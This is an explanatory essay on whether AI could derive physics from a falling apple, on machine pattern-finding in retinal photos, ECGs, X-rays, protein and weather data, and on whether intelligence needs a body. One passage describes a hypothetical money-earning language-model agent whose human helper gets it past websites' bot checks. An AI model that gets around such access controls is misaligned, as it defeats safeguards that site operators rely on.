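Several other theories explain the falling apple just as well as Newton's. titotal suggests that the ground might exert the same pull on everything, that the attraction might depend on some unseen property like electric charge, or that objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. The camera might also be on a spaceship with its engines running. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, while the others do not. Even if the AI guessed that masses attract, it could not tell how the force depends on distance. As the apple falls 2.2 centimetres towards the Earth's centre, some 6,400 kilometres away, the pull would grow by about seven parts in a billion under Newton's law and about ten parts in a billion if the force fell off with the cube of the distance, a difference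 too small for any webcam to show.

The general point follows from Bayes' rule, which states how evidence D should change the odds between two hypotheses A and B:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the AI starts out thinking a planet three times as likely as a spaceship accelerating at 9.8 m/s². Both hypotheses predict that the apple will have fallen about half a centimetre by the second frame and 2.2 centimetres by the third. When it does, the odds are still three to one. Analysing the frames further won't change them, for the same reason that processing an X-ray adds no information about the patient. More thought can change the starting odds, for instance by revealing that one hypothesis is simpler than it seemed, but the resulting preference comes from the AI's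 assumptions about simplicity, not from the video.

Einstein made this example famous. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts how he imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from the inside. This holds only where gravity is uniform. A planet pulls everything towards its centre, so two apples half a metre apart fall along slightly converging lines. Over the three frames they would come closer by 1.7 nanometres, while apples in the spaceship would fall in parallel. An instrument that can measure nanometres could therefore distinguish the two hypotheses, but a webcam could not. Thought is useful here for working out where the theories' predictions differ, and so which instrument would be worth building. If two theories predicted the same result for every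 possible observation, better sensors would not help us choose between them.

titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The post shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to deduce general relativity from them. Both come from computer graphics, and titotal reports that neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's was part of the code. One commenter answers that the programs behind such pictures are much more complicated than the real laws of physics, so an observer who prefers simple explanations should still favour real physics. Another argues that apples and grass as we know them could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry and nuclear reactions. An AI might therefore work out which simple laws could produce living things and favour those. Both replies are reasonable, but they work by raising the starting odds of real physics. They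 also ask for a vast amount of computation, since the AI would have to derive apples from fundamental laws.

### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

Part of the dispute comes from not distinguishing between thinking of a hypothesis and being justified in believing it. Yudkowsky writes that the AI would "invent" general relativity and consider it. titotal takes this to mean that the AI would assign the theory a decently high likelihood, but acknowledges that other readings are possible. If the AI merely considers the theory, the claim is plausible for a sufficiently powerful mind. A superintelligence that had explored curved geometry might well wonder whether the world is curved, among thousands of other hypotheses. The stronger reading fails because the video doesn't favour Einstein over Newton. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by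 about one part in a billion, and an AI that doesn't know the Earth's mass would in any case have to take the rate of fall from the video.

Astronomical evidence separated general relativity from Newton's theory. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and Newton's theory could not explain all of the shift. titotal gives the unexplained part as 38 arcseconds per century, but Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the correct figure of about 43. General relativity predicts an extra 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43.0. The other classic test was whether starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. Even with the corrected figure, a video of an apple could not reveal Mercury's shift unless the night sky was in the background.

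Einstein's case supports Yudkowsky on the first half of the distinction. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues, according to The Decoder, that Einstein faced no crisis in the data. Newton's physics had passed very precise tests, and astronomers had attributed Mercury's extra shift to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein formulated general relativity years before anyone measured the bending of starlight, so a mind can reach the right theory before the decisive evidence exists. But reaching it is not enough. A hidden planet and a new theory of gravity could both account for Mercury's orbit, and astronomers needed other observations to decide between them.

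Between merely inventing a theory and believing it there is a middle position, which may be closest to what Yudkowsky meant: the AI gives general relativity enough probability to make it worth testing. Whether it would depends largely on how simple the theory is, and the best replies in the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* concern exactly this. One commenter points out that general relativity also predicts Newton's formula, to a very good approximation, so seeing Newton's formula at work is no evidence for Newton over Einstein. Newton's theory then leads only if it is simpler to begin with. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

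R_μν − ½R g_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. titotal objects that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and just write F = mg. The commenter replies that this confuses a law that is short to state with one that is quick to calculate. Solomonoff induction favours laws that are short to state, regardless of how quick they are to calculate. The equation above is short partly because it leaves out the definitions of curved geometry, but flat space needs defining too, which we may overlook because we are used to it.

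Solomonoff's weights halve a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to specify it. If general relativity takes 100 bits more than Newton's theory, its prior probability is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and three frames that fit both theories equally well don't change that ratio. If it takes 10 bits fewer, its prior probability is about a thousand times higher. Nobody in the discussion has counted the bits. A commenter cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits, but gives no derivation. titotal later concedes that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, though not for an AI that has seen three pictures.

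Some commenters think the AI could also get that knowledge from the picture, starting with the apple's colours. If it could reconstruct the spectrum of the light, it might work out electromagnetism, from which relativity is easier to derive. titotal answers that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which are not enough to reconstruct a spectrum. The commenter who raised the idea agrees that this makes the problem substantially harder. A better sensor, such as a spectrograph, would help a great deal. The same commenter also suggests that the inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, where any influence spreading evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance. titotal accepts that the AI might consider it, but notes that nothing in three frames indicates that gravity varies with distance.

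Counting only the length of the laws may also leave out most of the hypothesis. A hypothesis has to predict pixels, so it must also specify that there is a camera, where it points, and that it stands on a planet with apples. One commenter, discussing a theoretical agent called AIXI that is built on Solomonoff induction, expects the rules connecting the laws to the pixels to be much longer than the laws themselves. AIXI might then choose more complicated laws that are easier to connect to the pixels. Another commenter thinks a megabyte or so would be enough for the connecting rules, and that a gigabyte of richer video, with sky and ground in view, might be enough for AIXI to find the real laws. These are guesses, and no real computer could run AIXI.

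At least one project has directly tested whether an AI can invent theories. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a short Croatian news item, that a project called Machina Mirabilis restricted an AI to knowledge from the start of the twentieth century, and that the AI failed to discover relativity or quantum physics by itself. A single failure by a present-day system is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but it suggests that current AI systems may be limited by their ability to invent theories well before they are limited by the data.

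titotal readily admits that no real AI would be as restricted as the one in the thought experiment. An AI that can read physics books does not have to rediscover general relativity from apples. The harder cases are questions that no existing observation answers. Physicists already have several theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, and Science 2.0 points out that what they lack is experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI might invent a better theory than any of these, and it would still have to wait for an experiment.

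## Patterns machines have found in data from existing instruments

Physicists need new experiments to choose between theories of quantum gravity, but data that people already collect may answer some other questions. When a machine finds a pattern in a signal that no human reader had noticed, it has outperformed people using data from the same sensor. Nobody can count the patterns that remain unnoticed, but medicine offers some of the best clues, because hospitals hold millions of old images and recordings alongside the patients' diagnoses.

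### Age and sex in photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* describes how Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

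The networks predicted sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with some feature than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the earlier example of a noisy pneumonia sensor, where no rule could be right more than 69.1% of the time, the highest possible AUC is 0.76.

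The same photographs revealed much less about some other things:

| Target | Network's average error | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |

The networks more than halved the error for age but cut it by only 9% for body mass index, which can be measured with a scale and a tape measure. How much undiscovered information a signal contains therefore depends heavily on what is being predicted. The networks also predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. A standard risk calculator scored 0.72, but the test group had only 150 such events, so neither figure is precise.

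The test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, so the test could have missed a network that relied on some quirk of those sources rather than on the eye itself. Such a quirk is unlikely to explain the predictions of sex, since men and women go to the same clinics. Poplin and colleagues also made maps of the regions that mattered most for each prediction, and showed 100 images to eye doctors who did not know which prediction they were looking at. The maps tended to highlight blood vessels for age and blood pressure, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, for sex. For body mass index, they highlighted either nothing in particular or the edge of the picture. The maps came from separate, smaller networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the better networks. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024)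 describes a stricter test, in which a model had to detect high blood pressure from only the outlines of the blood vessels. It was right 60.94% of the time, so the vessels contain some of the signal, but not much.

### Heart disease in electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap and very common test that records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. To see the heart's structure, such as its valves and the thickness of its walls, doctors use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs more and is harder to get.

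In 2019 Attia and colleagues tried to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle, the heart's main chamber, from the ECG alone. According to *Applications, challenges and future directions of artificial intelligence in cardio‐oncology*, they developed their network using ECGs from more than 40,000 patients and tested it on 52,870. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* gives the AUC as 0.93. The network detected 86.3% of the patients with the condition and correctly ruled it out in 85.7% of those without it. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had a weak ventricle, the network would detect 43 of them and raise 136 false alarms, so about one flagged person in four would have the condition. This is accurate enough to decide who should have an ultrasound scan, but not to make a diagnosis.

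Some of the false alarms may have been early detections. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* reports that patients the network flagged had four times the usual risk of developing a weak ventricle later. The ECG may have changed before the ultrasound did, or the network may have picked up other risk factors, such as age. Either way, the ECG contained information about the patient's future that the ultrasound result did not fully capture. The same review describes a network trained on nearly 650,000 ECGs to recognise patients who sometimes have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from recordings made while their rhythm was normal.

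More recently, Pierre Elias of Columbia University led the development of EchoNext, a network that checks an ECG for several structural heart problems at once, including weak pumping, valve disease and thickened walls. He recalls in Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* that medical schools taught students an ECG could not reveal structural disease. His team trained EchoNext on ECGs and ultrasound results from 230,000 patients.

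The researchers compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists on 3,200 ECG readings. EchoNext scored 77% and the cardiologists 64%. Cardiologists who saw the AI's output scored 69%, according to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group where Elias works. These scores may not be directly comparable. Columbia DBMI describes the 77% as the share of heart problems that EchoNext identified and the 64% as the cardiologists' accuracy, which would be two different measures. The cardiologists also had no access to the patients' medical histories and could not examine them, according to an ICNS news item on the study. This makes the test a better comparison of how well each reads the same ECGs, but weaker evidence about who would do better in a clinic.

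The team then ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors the results. It flagged about 9% as high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of these had an echocardiogram for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of those scans found structural disease, about twice the usual rate for a first scan. The rate might be lower among the flagged patients who weren't scanned, since their doctors presumably saw less cause for concern. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the tool. *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage*, another team's study of 51,055 patients at one hospital, found similar patterns in ECGs stored as pictures, with an AUC of 0.87.

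### The body or a shortcut

A model can classify a medical image correctly for a reason unrelated to the patient's body. Suppose a training set combines equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals. At one, 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the other 10% do. A model that only recognises the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the film, will be right 85% of the time if it predicts pneumonia for every patient at the first hospital and for none at the second. But it cannot tell which patients within either hospital have pneumonia. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites models for both COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to recognise where an image came from.

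A shortcut is consistent with the limit on what processing can extract from a signal, because the marker carries information about pneumonia in the combined training set. But mutual information depends on the population of patients and images, and that information disappears when the population changes. The obvious test is to try the model on a different population.

Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. They took EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public release of EchoNext that the New York team had built from their own patients' data, and applied it unchanged to 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The AUC for any structural disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the original test set. A model that had learned only patterns specific to New York hospitals would have done far worse.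 Performance varied more on individual conditions, with the AUC staying at 0.806 for a leaking mitral valve but falling from 0.859 to 0.783 for a narrowed aortic valve.

EchoNext-Mini's probabilities were much too high for every individual condition. It gave an average probability of 40% for a narrowed aortic valve, which only 5.1% of the Boston patients had. Its probabilities were also too high on the original test set, so the move to Boston did not cause the problem. The model receives the patient's age and sex along with the ECG. Since heart disease becomes more common with age, part of its score may come from the patient's age rather than the ECG.

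Some shortcuts still work when a network is tested on X-rays from a different hospital. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believed was impossible to see in an X-ray. They treated race as a social category, not as genetic ancestry. They used three chest X-ray collections covering about 244,000 patients, according to the counts in the preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). When networks trained on one collection were tested on another, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still between 0.96 and 0.98.

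Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the result. They predicted race from age, sex, disease and body build without any image, and got an AUC of only 0.65. When they hid the brightest parts of the image, which mostly show bone, the AUC was still about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also still worked. In the preprint, a network that was given only one-ninth of the image had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on which ninth. The researchers also filtered out the large structures so thoroughly that they couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray, and a network trained on such pictures still did well.

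These tests rule out several explanations but do not identify what the networks use. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used counts of how many pixels had each brightness, which discard all the anatomy, and could still identify race to some degree. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, links the result partly to how staff take the image. Testing on a single machine would not exclude this, because staff can use the same machine differently for different patients. The networks are clearly better than radiologists at predicting recorded race from these images, but it is still unclear whether they have discovered anything about the body.

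A local pattern can be useful to a hospital as long as it continues to hold there. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes a researcher who advises training models on a hospital's own data whenever there is enough of it. But only patterns that still hold when the hospital, machine and staff change are good evidence that existing instruments had recorded more about patients than doctors could see.

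### What AlphaFold owed to older experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, uses no new instrument and predicts many of these shapes from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment.

Known protein sequences already contained some clues to how proteins fold. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it. Over millions of years, related species therefore accumulate paired changes, and a program that compares their sequences can infer which parts of the chain lie close to each other. Scientists had noticed this long before AlphaFold, but AlphaFold was much better than earlier methods at using these clues to predict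 a protein's complete shape.

AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's structure from its sequence by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that experimenters have collected since the 1970s. Experimenters measured most of these structures by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and the rest with magnetic resonance or electron microscopes. The organisers of the contest that made AlphaFold famous also needed newly measured structures, which the competitors had not seen, to mark the predictions. AlphaFold recognises more from a given sequence than earlier programs did, which is same-input superiority, but it acquired that skill from decades of work with expensive instruments. It does worst where those experiments and the sequence archives provide little data, such as on proteins with few known relatives.

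### How observations become a weather forecast

The effects of the sensors and of the system interpreting their data are easier to separate in weather forecasting than in medicine. A forecast can fail because the observations were poor, the model of the atmosphere was wrong, or small errors grew too fast for anyone to follow. Forecasters can vary the observations and the model, and use simulations to study how errors grow.

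A forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations leave many gaps, so weather centres combine their readings with an earlier forecast for the same moment. For a single temperature, the rule is

x = x_f + (y − x_f) × σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_y²)

where x_f is the forecast, y is the thermometer reading, and σ_f and σ_y are their typical errors. If the forecast is 10 °C with an error of 2 degrees and the reading is 12 °C with an error of 1 degree, the estimate is 11.6 °C with an error of 0.9, which is better than either alone. Weather centres solve a far larger version of this problem. In one common method, they search for the starting state from which their model's own run best fits all the observations over a stretch of time. The model's faults can therefore get into the starting state, especially in regions with few observations.

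GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, learned to forecast from the years 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, the European weather centre's reconstruction of past weather. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction to forecast further ahead. When DeepMind published it in 2023, it was more accurate on most measures than the centre's best conventional single forecast up to ten days ahead, with no new kind of observation. The improvement was real and came from better use of existing data, but the error scores overstate it somewhat. Training to minimise squared error over several days leads a model to blur features whose position it can't predict, because a storm in the wrong place adds more error than no storm at all. GraphCast also depends indirectly on conventional models, because the European centre used one to produce ERA5.

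### How much better observations could help

If an error in the starting state doubled every day, halving the initial error would extend the useful forecast by one day, and reducing it tenfold would extend the forecast by 3.3 days. Each further day would require halving the error again, but there would be no final limit on how far ahead a forecast could reach.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit on forecasting. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to larger scales. Suppose observing features half as wide adds four days to a forecast, halving the width again adds two, and the next halving adds one. If the gains keep shrinking this way, the total never reaches eight days, however fine the observations. Meteorologists have usually put the limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric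 Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review later estimates. In one, cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others, based on more detailed simulations, put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Weather centres measure the value of an instrument by running the same forecasts with and without its data. Leaving out satellite data makes forecasts worse, most of all in the Southern Hemisphere, where oceans leave large gaps between weather balloons. Centres can also start one centre's model from another's estimate of the atmosphere. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises such swaps as showing that errors which vary from case to case tend to come from the starting state, while persistent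 biases tend to come from the model.

### A forecast that knew the answer

In a 2025 experiment, Vonich and Hakim tested how good a GraphCast forecast could be with the best possible starting state. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and traced the error back through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced it. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods, up to 14 days. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020.

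At ten days, the average error fell by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and tuned the starting state against 32 days of weather. These forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and were practically useful for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the typical errors in such estimates.

The tuning requires the weather of the following weeks, so no forecaster could have done it at the time. It used hindsight because the aim was to find out whether a starting state that leads to a good long forecast exists at all. But this means the tuned state contains information from the future, so the 86% improvement does not come from a pattern that a cleverer reader could have found in the original observations. Vonich and Hakim also added the average of all 732 corrections to every starting state,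 which requires no knowledge of the particular day. This reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement was therefore specific to the day, and a forecaster would need that information in advance, perhaps from better sensors or from better use of the readings already available.

The tuning might also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. If so, the tuned states should help a different model less. Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a separately developed network. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Pangu-Weather could use only part of each tuned state, so this comparison probably understates how much of the correction was real.

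In their 2026 paper, they left the starting state alone for 36 dates in 2017 and adjusted a small part of GraphCast instead. This reduced the forecast error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from tuning the starting state and 80% from tuning both. A separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. A good fit to past weather therefore does not show whether the sensors or the model caused the error.

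They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Measured by the error in a standard pressure-related map, the benefit to GraphCast from changing the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. The part of the change that helps both models is more likely to correct a real error in the estimate of the atmosphere, although both models learned from ERA5 and may share its mistakes. So some of the forecast error probably comes from the starting state, but much less than the original 86% suggests.

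This also weakens the case against the two-week limit. GraphCast works on a coarse grid and lacks the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz described, so it may be more predictable than the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim replied in 2025 that their forecasts had followed the real weather for a month, not another run of GraphCast. That is a good answer unless the tuning had fitted the details of each month. In 2026 they wrote that the newer results make their earlier interpretation less certain, and they could not separate genuine correction from overfitting.

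### Whether to improve the instrument or the reader

EchoNext extracted more from the same ECGs than the cardiologists did, so the cardiologists had not used all the information in them. If several very different readers stop improving at the same score, the next gain is more likely to come from a better instrument than from a better reader, though the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible with the existing data, remains unknown.

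How directly the instrument responds to the target also matters. EchoNext-Mini's weakest result in Boston was for thickened heart walls, with an AUC of 0.679. Thick muscle changes the heart's electrical signal only indirectly, whereas an ultrasound scan measures the wall itself. More ECGs might raise the score, but ultrasound is the better way to find the thickness of a particular patient's heart wall.

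Models that are better at finding patterns in existing data often depend on better instruments during training. EchoNext could learn what a diseased heart looks like in an ECG only because 230,000 patients had also had ultrasound scans, just as AlphaFold needed measured protein structures. Once trained, such a model can work from the cheaper signal alone. An AI looking for undiscovered patterns in old data would also need correct answers to learn from, or some other way to check its guesses.

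Better analysis of data from existing instruments can also increase demand for better instruments. EchoNext is designed to identify, from an ECG, who should have an ultrasound scan. In its silent run, 45% of the patients it flagged did not have a scan within the year, and rereading their ECGs would be a poor substitute for one.

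## What a body might add: meaning, action and knowledge of causes

EchoNext learned to find heart disease in ECGs without physical contact with patients. People who think better recognition requires learning through a body may reply that the network only matches one set of numbers to another, without understanding what a heart is. Their full argument has three steps: a system recognises things well only if its symbols mean something to it, symbols get their meaning from contact with the things they stand for, and such contact requires a body. Each step can fail separately, and most works cited for the argument support only one of them.

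### A dictionary that leads only to more words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad made the best-known case that meaning requires contact with the world. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so every definition leads to more unknown words. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, even with all of Chinese literature to read. A program that handles symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position as that first-language learner, and any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

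His proposed solution starts from the senses. A system keeps internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which lets it judge whether two inputs are alike. It also learns which features separate one category, such as horses, from everything that looks similar, and attaches a name to those features. Once it has grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise the first zebra it sees. Only a basic set of words needs direct contact with the world, because descriptions built from those words can ground the rest.

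The learner in the zebra example doesn't need to move. Harnad leaves motor skills aside, though he expects them to matter as much as the senses, and he suggests that a neural network could learn the features from sensory patterns paired with their names. An X-ray model trained on labelled films fits this description fairly well. But according to Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, Harnad argued in 2024 that adding pictures to a language model only turns the Chinese–Chinese dictionary into a Chinese–image one, because the model receives the images as statistical codes and does not perceive them. His 1990 network also had to receive its patterns in some form, so it isn't obvious how the two differ. The difference may be what he called the "history of behavioral interactions" with objects, in which case a body would matter after all.

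Harnad's paper gives less support to the idea that recognition requires meaning. In a footnote, he says that grounding is strictly a problem for explaining the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance engineers wanted, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. His example is a program that describes a scene sensibly but turns out to lack the information that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. He expected such blunders to keep appearing however many facts programmers added, a prediction that researchers can test on AI systems.

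Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that these models get around symbol grounding without solving it, because they use text written by people who had already connected the words to the world. In the paper's formal scheme, a person can reach conclusions about the world by reading or by direct experience, while a language model can do so only through text. The paper defines an answer as a hallucination if it goes beyond what an ideally well-informed person could conclude from reliable content, even if the answer is true. The scheme suits chatbots but is of little help with EchoNext, which is linked to hearts through electrodes and ultrasound scans. These involve instruments in contact with the world, but not a body.

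### Robots that used the world as their model

Rodney Brooks went further than Harnad and argued that contact does require a body. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s, turned sensor readings into an internal model of the room, planned a route in it and then moved. They were extremely slow, and most of the computing went into perception and building the model. Another robot, the Cart, lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, describes robots that kept checking their sensors and had no central model of the world, and reports that they did better than the Cart at comparable tasks with much less computation.

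Such a robot can often skip pattern recognition. To avoid a moving object, for example, it needs to know where the object is now, not what it is or whether it is the same one it sensed two minutes ago. Brooks gives the example of Pengi, a program that tracked "the bee that is chasing me now" without giving each bee an identity. But Pengi played a video game and had no physical body, so it was constant interaction with its surroundings, rather than a body, that made identifying each bee unnecessary.

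Brooks gives two reasons why intelligent systems need bodies. The first is that a robot in a real room has to cope with everything there, whereas the designer of a simulation can leave out the difficult parts without noticing. This is a good reason to test systems in the physical world, but it doesn't show that they must learn there. The second is Harnad's regress of definitions, which Brooks thinks stops only when a system takes part in the world and perceives it continuously. Otherwise, he thinks, everything is "random symbols" to the system.

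*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argues that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for studying such agents. A program that deletes a file changes what it will find when it next looks, just as a robot does when it moves a chair. Kirsh (1991) makes a different objection in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*. He grants that well-tuned perception can produce a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour without any reasoning, but thinks that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do.

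Brooks expected his approach to cover all of intelligence eventually, but called this an empirical question. He wrote that the way people are biologically organised is clearly sufficient for human intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary.

### Whether grounding is enough without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body. They take five definitions of intelligence from the literature and argue that any agent with four properties would satisfy them all: motivation, the ability to predict signals, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They then ask whether each property requires a body.

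Motivation requires an agent to rank some states of the world above others. Symbols don't come with such a ranking, so it has to be grounded in something outside them, which could be a person's feedback on a program's answers. In their view, prediction requires no grounding, and software can learn about causes by acting in a digital environment. Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to find better ones, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both. They conclude that intelligence doesn't require a body, because no property on the list requires one.

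On this account the first step of the body argument looks weak, because pattern recognition is the closest of the four properties to prediction. If prediction needs no grounding, a system could in principle recognise pneumonia on X-rays extremely well even if the word "pneumonia" meant nothing to it. The system would need correct labels to learn from, and someone would have to establish those through contact with patients, but the system would not need that contact.

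The list of properties, however, leaves out physical intuition, the sense of how objects fall, slide and support one another. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. They reason that intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, and that an agent that operates on the internet has no use for a sense of gravity. But one of the five definitions they rely on measures intelligence by success in a wide range of environments, which surely includes the physical world. The omission matters even more for pattern recognition, because many of the interesting patterns are in physical things such as lungs, weather and moving objects.

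In an appendix they argue that a system could also learn physical intuition without a body, and cite programs that learned concepts such as gravity from images. But they admit that this is extremely inefficient, and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to model physical intuition. They also expect embodied AI to come first, so they concede much of the weaker version of the body claim, that doing without a body is possible but very inefficient.

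Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that a system that learns from text would miss skills that are difficult to put into words, such as judging how hard to grip an egg. They reply that systems can also learn from other kinds of digital data. A digital recording can capture a continuous signal without loss if it takes samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency, and human senses have a limited resolution anyway. This shows that data could represent what a hand feels, but not that anyone has recorded it. A robot with a hand would be an obvious way to record it.

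Their main example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It writes and sells small programs, compares how much each activity brings in, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money for it, verifies its identity and gets it past the checks that websites use to block bots. The human contributes no ideas, so the example suggests that this kind of planning needs no body. But the agent still depends on a person, who has a body, for some of its actions in the world.

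### What follows from the fact that every known mind has a body

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), by contrast, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, came out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that evolution links the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to that of humans. They also expect an agent that explores its surroundings to learn which outcomes are good or bad for it, and so to adapt when the surroundings change.

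Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Fellous and colleagues count a physical, biological or simulated system as embodied if it has sensors, means of acting and constant feedback from its environment. Ma and Narayanan call a system embodied only if it is present in the physical world. A simulated dog in a simulated garden is therefore embodied under the first definition but not the second, though both groups could accept that it might become intelligent. They still seem to disagree about the money-making program, which acts and gets feedback but has no limbs or shape even in simulation.

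The argument from known examples is also weaker than it looks, because every agreed case of intelligence not only has a body but is also alive, made of cells and descended from other animals, and few people would conclude that intelligence requires cells. To show that the body matters, one would have to compare systems that differ in little else. The workshop paper makes such a test harder by saying that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, while embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. If a system without a body passed every test, a defender of this view could still call its intelligence simulated. That reply would not work for pattern recognition, where a test can show whether a system finds the tumour.

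Bakshi, an attorney who surveys what general intelligence would require, takes a position between the two. He finds good evidence that people build their concepts on bodily experience. English speakers, for example, talk about "grasping" an idea, and about prices "rising" when a number gets larger. He concludes that it goes beyond the evidence to claim that a system without a body cannot reach general intelligence. He defends the more moderate claim that embodied experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. That is still quite a strong claim, because evidence about how people acquire a concept doesn't show that there is no other way to acquire it. The claim is also only about training on language, so it leaves open what pictures, video or instrument readings could add.

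Bakshi separates two things that a body might provide, meaning and knowledge of causes. He argues that a system could connect every symbol to the right object and still know only which things occur together, not what would happen if someone changed one of them. This is a reason to consider the action claim, that better recognition needs interventions, apart from the argument about meaning.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

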